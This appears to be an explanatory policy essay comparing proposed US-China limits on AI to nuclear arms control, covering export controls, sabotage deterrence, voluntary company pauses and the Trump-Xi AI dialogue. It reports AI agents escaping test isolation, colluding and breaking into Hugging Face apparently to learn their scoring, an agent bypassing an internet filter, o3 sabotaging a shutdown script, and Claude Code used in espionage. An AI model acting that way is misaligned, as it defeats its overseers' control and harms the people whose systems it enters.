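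Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and talent. They cite estimates that Western control over these supplies will last another five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it last ten.

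The objection to counting is strong against a limit on what models can do but weaker against a compute ceiling, which would count some of the inputs they list. Their own policy also depends on tracking chips, and they describe how badly that works. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Still, an embargo can tolerate more leakage than a treaty. If a tenth of the forbidden chips get through, the embargo slows China down anyway, but the same number of hidden chips could be enough to exceed a low ceiling within days.

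Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would welcome limits because it is behind does not fit the nuclear record well. The Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964, when it was behind in missiles, and China now refuses nuclear talks. A ceiling at today's level would lock in the American lead. The Chinese proposals they criticize, from July 2025, were for international cooperation, technology sharing and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Those would help a country that was catching up, but a compute ceiling might not.

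### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI would frighten its rivals, who would fear both its success and its losing control of what it had built. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first covertly, then by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They think it already describes the position of the AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance which steps would provoke which response.

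This is partly a reply to people who want to race. Dodge and Hochberg treat American speed and export controls as things the United States can pursue alone, and do not discuss what China might do to stop the United States if it were about to win.

Deterrence by sabotage is less stable than deterrence by retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until missiles have landed, because its submarines will survive. A saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, based on an estimate of how close the rival is, and satellites could not detect a breakthrough in algorithms. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its data centers or split them into smaller ones, which would make those estimates less accurate. Both sides would need to know how large a training run would provoke an attack, and if they settled on a figure, it would be close to a ceiling enforced by threats instead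 of inspections.

Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. He published an essay on November 22, 2026, saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

Extra warheads add little to a secure second-strike force. If the benefits of a lead in AI leveled off in the same way, governments would give up little by accepting limits. But if the leader could use its advantage to disarm or permanently outgrow everyone else, no government that expected to win would agree to limits, and those that expected to lose would try to stop the leader.

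The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Suppose that two countries' research output doubles every 12 months and one country is six months ahead. Its output is 1.4 times the other's (2 to the power 0.5). If AI systems speed up the work so that output doubles every month in both countries, the same six-month lead makes the leader's output 64 times the other's (2 to the power 6).

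Nuclear history suggests that even a large lead can be hard to use. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but that did not stop the Soviet program or loosen Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. Today, an advantage over a country that can retaliate would have to be almost perfect to be worth using. If a country had 400 warheads on submarines and an AI-assisted attack destroyed or intercepted 95 percent of them, 20 would still get through. China's force is smaller and easier to threaten than Russia's, so Beijing has more to fear from an American lead.

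A leader could gain a great deal without challenging those forces. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 report that one of its models had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. A government with such a model could break into a rival's networks until the rival found and fixed the same flaws. The advantage may not last long, but a few months could be enough in a war.

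Leads in AI have so far been short. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 wiped about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, because investors saw a Chinese model that was good enough for many tasks and far cheaper. They think DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the answers of Western models. If so, a leader passes part of its advantage to its followers as soon as it sells access to its models. That would change if the leader kept its best systems for its own research.

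Governments do not yet have the evidence to decide whether to accept a ceiling or a halt. McNamara's analysts could estimate how much destruction the four-hundredth warhead would add. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the next hundredfold increase in compute, and a government that does not know what it would be giving up will be slow to sign an agreement.

### Danger in use and danger in the making

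Some of the harm from AI comes from how governments choose to use it. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code software in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. The software did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four break-ins succeeded. An equally equipped rival could retaliate with similar attacks, so parity might discourage the worst ones, though parity has never stopped spying.

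Other harm has come from companies testing their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents, AI systems that can operate computers on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR investigated and reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Nobody had ordered the attack, and a balance of power between governments would not have prevented it. The damage was far smaller than the catastrophe MIRI predicts. The case shows that developers can lose control of a test, but it does not show how much worse such a failure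 could be.

Combining the two disputes shows why people who agree that AI is dangerous recommend such different policies.

| | The danger is a rival's use of AI | The danger is in making the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage levels off** | A ceiling near parity, with inspections | A halt below the danger level |
| **A lead could be decisive** | Racing ahead, or threatening to sabotage a rival's bid | A halt that binds every country able to build the system |

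Dodge and Hochberg worry mostly about a rival's use of AI, but they also cite a Palisade Research experiment. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 7 of 100 runs when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it is very important to keep such systems from spreading. They do not explain how a faster American program would make American systems safer, and the July attack began at an American company.

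### Companies that halted on their own

Since July 2026 two companies have paused some of their own training, which is the best evidence so far on voluntary halts. For two weeks OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

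OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with software tools for its most capable models. It gave no end date. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The company also shelved a successor to Astra that it had planned to release in October.

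These pauses show that a company can stop quickly and at its own expense. But in each case the company was responding to a failure in its own systems and did not make its pause conditional on others stopping. Outsiders mostly had to take its word for what had stopped. Other developers carried on, and on September 30 Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. The 1958 test moratorium lasted longer because each side could detect most of the other's explosions and would have resumed testing if the other had.

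Anthropic has also weakened its promise to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its safety policy in February and will no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. A company following this rule would probably keep going in a close race, which is when MIRI and Amodei most want restraint. Governments would face the same temptation, with military power at stake as well as revenue.

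### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

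In a speech on November 10, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. He did not mention a limit on training, chips or anything else.

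Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements issued after the meeting.

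The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". A Czech report, Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that China's foreign ministry said nothing about limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

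Trump then went further, at least in words, announcing at a press briefing on November 20 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. He gave no details or dates, so any guardrails could turn out to be limits or more rules like the one on military decisions.

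The US administration has chosen voluntary commitments. In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Trump called morally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord self-regulation. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The auditors could give the United States some practice in checking AI companies, but China would have no access to their findings.

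### Confidence-building measures

In War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan classes the dialogue and incident channel in the September agreement as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In her assessment, they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they come without verification or enforcement.

The Cold War model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading its actions. In 1987 the two governments added centers for exchanging nuclear notifications, and in 2013 they expanded the centers' work to include cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

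Lonergan thinks AI creates similar risks of accidental war. She writes that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over false intelligence that an AI system had produced. In experiments, some language models have also tended to recommend using nuclear weapons in simulated crises. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests another use for the channel. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese government computers during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by Washington, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

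Such measures are easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind. Lonergan also warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself. She doubts AI arms control is possible soon, because New START has just expired, cheating would be hard to detect, and neither government knows what military advantage it would be giving up.

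Researchers who want the dialogue to last advise starting small. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modeled partly on the talks that the American and Chinese militaries hold about safety at sea. They find that such talks last when they are regular, cover a narrow subject and give both sides something practical. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, suggests that the two countries begin with misuse by non-state groups, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is the easiest place to start because neither government would have to restrain itself. The essay lists malfunctions of advanced AI separately, and working on those would mean discussing each country's own laboratories.

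The hotline came six years before the SALT talks and nine years before the first ceiling on strategic weapons. The AI dialogue could lead to limits in the same way, but the Soviet Union was also catching up in missiles in the 1960s, and that mattered at least as much as the hotline.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also wants to watch it carefully. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he urged American communities to welcome data centers and threatened to penalize companies that build them abroad. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Lonergan describes AI as central to the plan.

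The United States also thinks it can restrict China without restricting itself. Its export rules already impose a one-sided limit on Chinese compute that China never accepted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers but none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. In November the department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centers abroad. Neither side in 1972 could control the other's missile supply this way. Under a mutual ceiling, Washington would have to limit its own chips in return for a limit on China's that it believes it already has.

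American interest in a ceiling depends on how far behind China is. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which gives the United States little reason to bargain now. But Trump acknowledged that if American companies do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The United States agreed to freeze missile launchers in 1972, when it had stopped adding them and the Soviet Union had not. If Chinese production of advanced chips put the United States at a similar disadvantage, a ceiling would appeal more to Washington and less to Beijing. Until then, American negotiators could offer chip sales in exchange for inspections, but Congress is moving toward tighter export controls.

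Domestic politics could still push the United States toward limits. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their vote in the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither proposal would bind China, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Democrats hold 56 of the 100 seats, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support a treaty if every senator voted.
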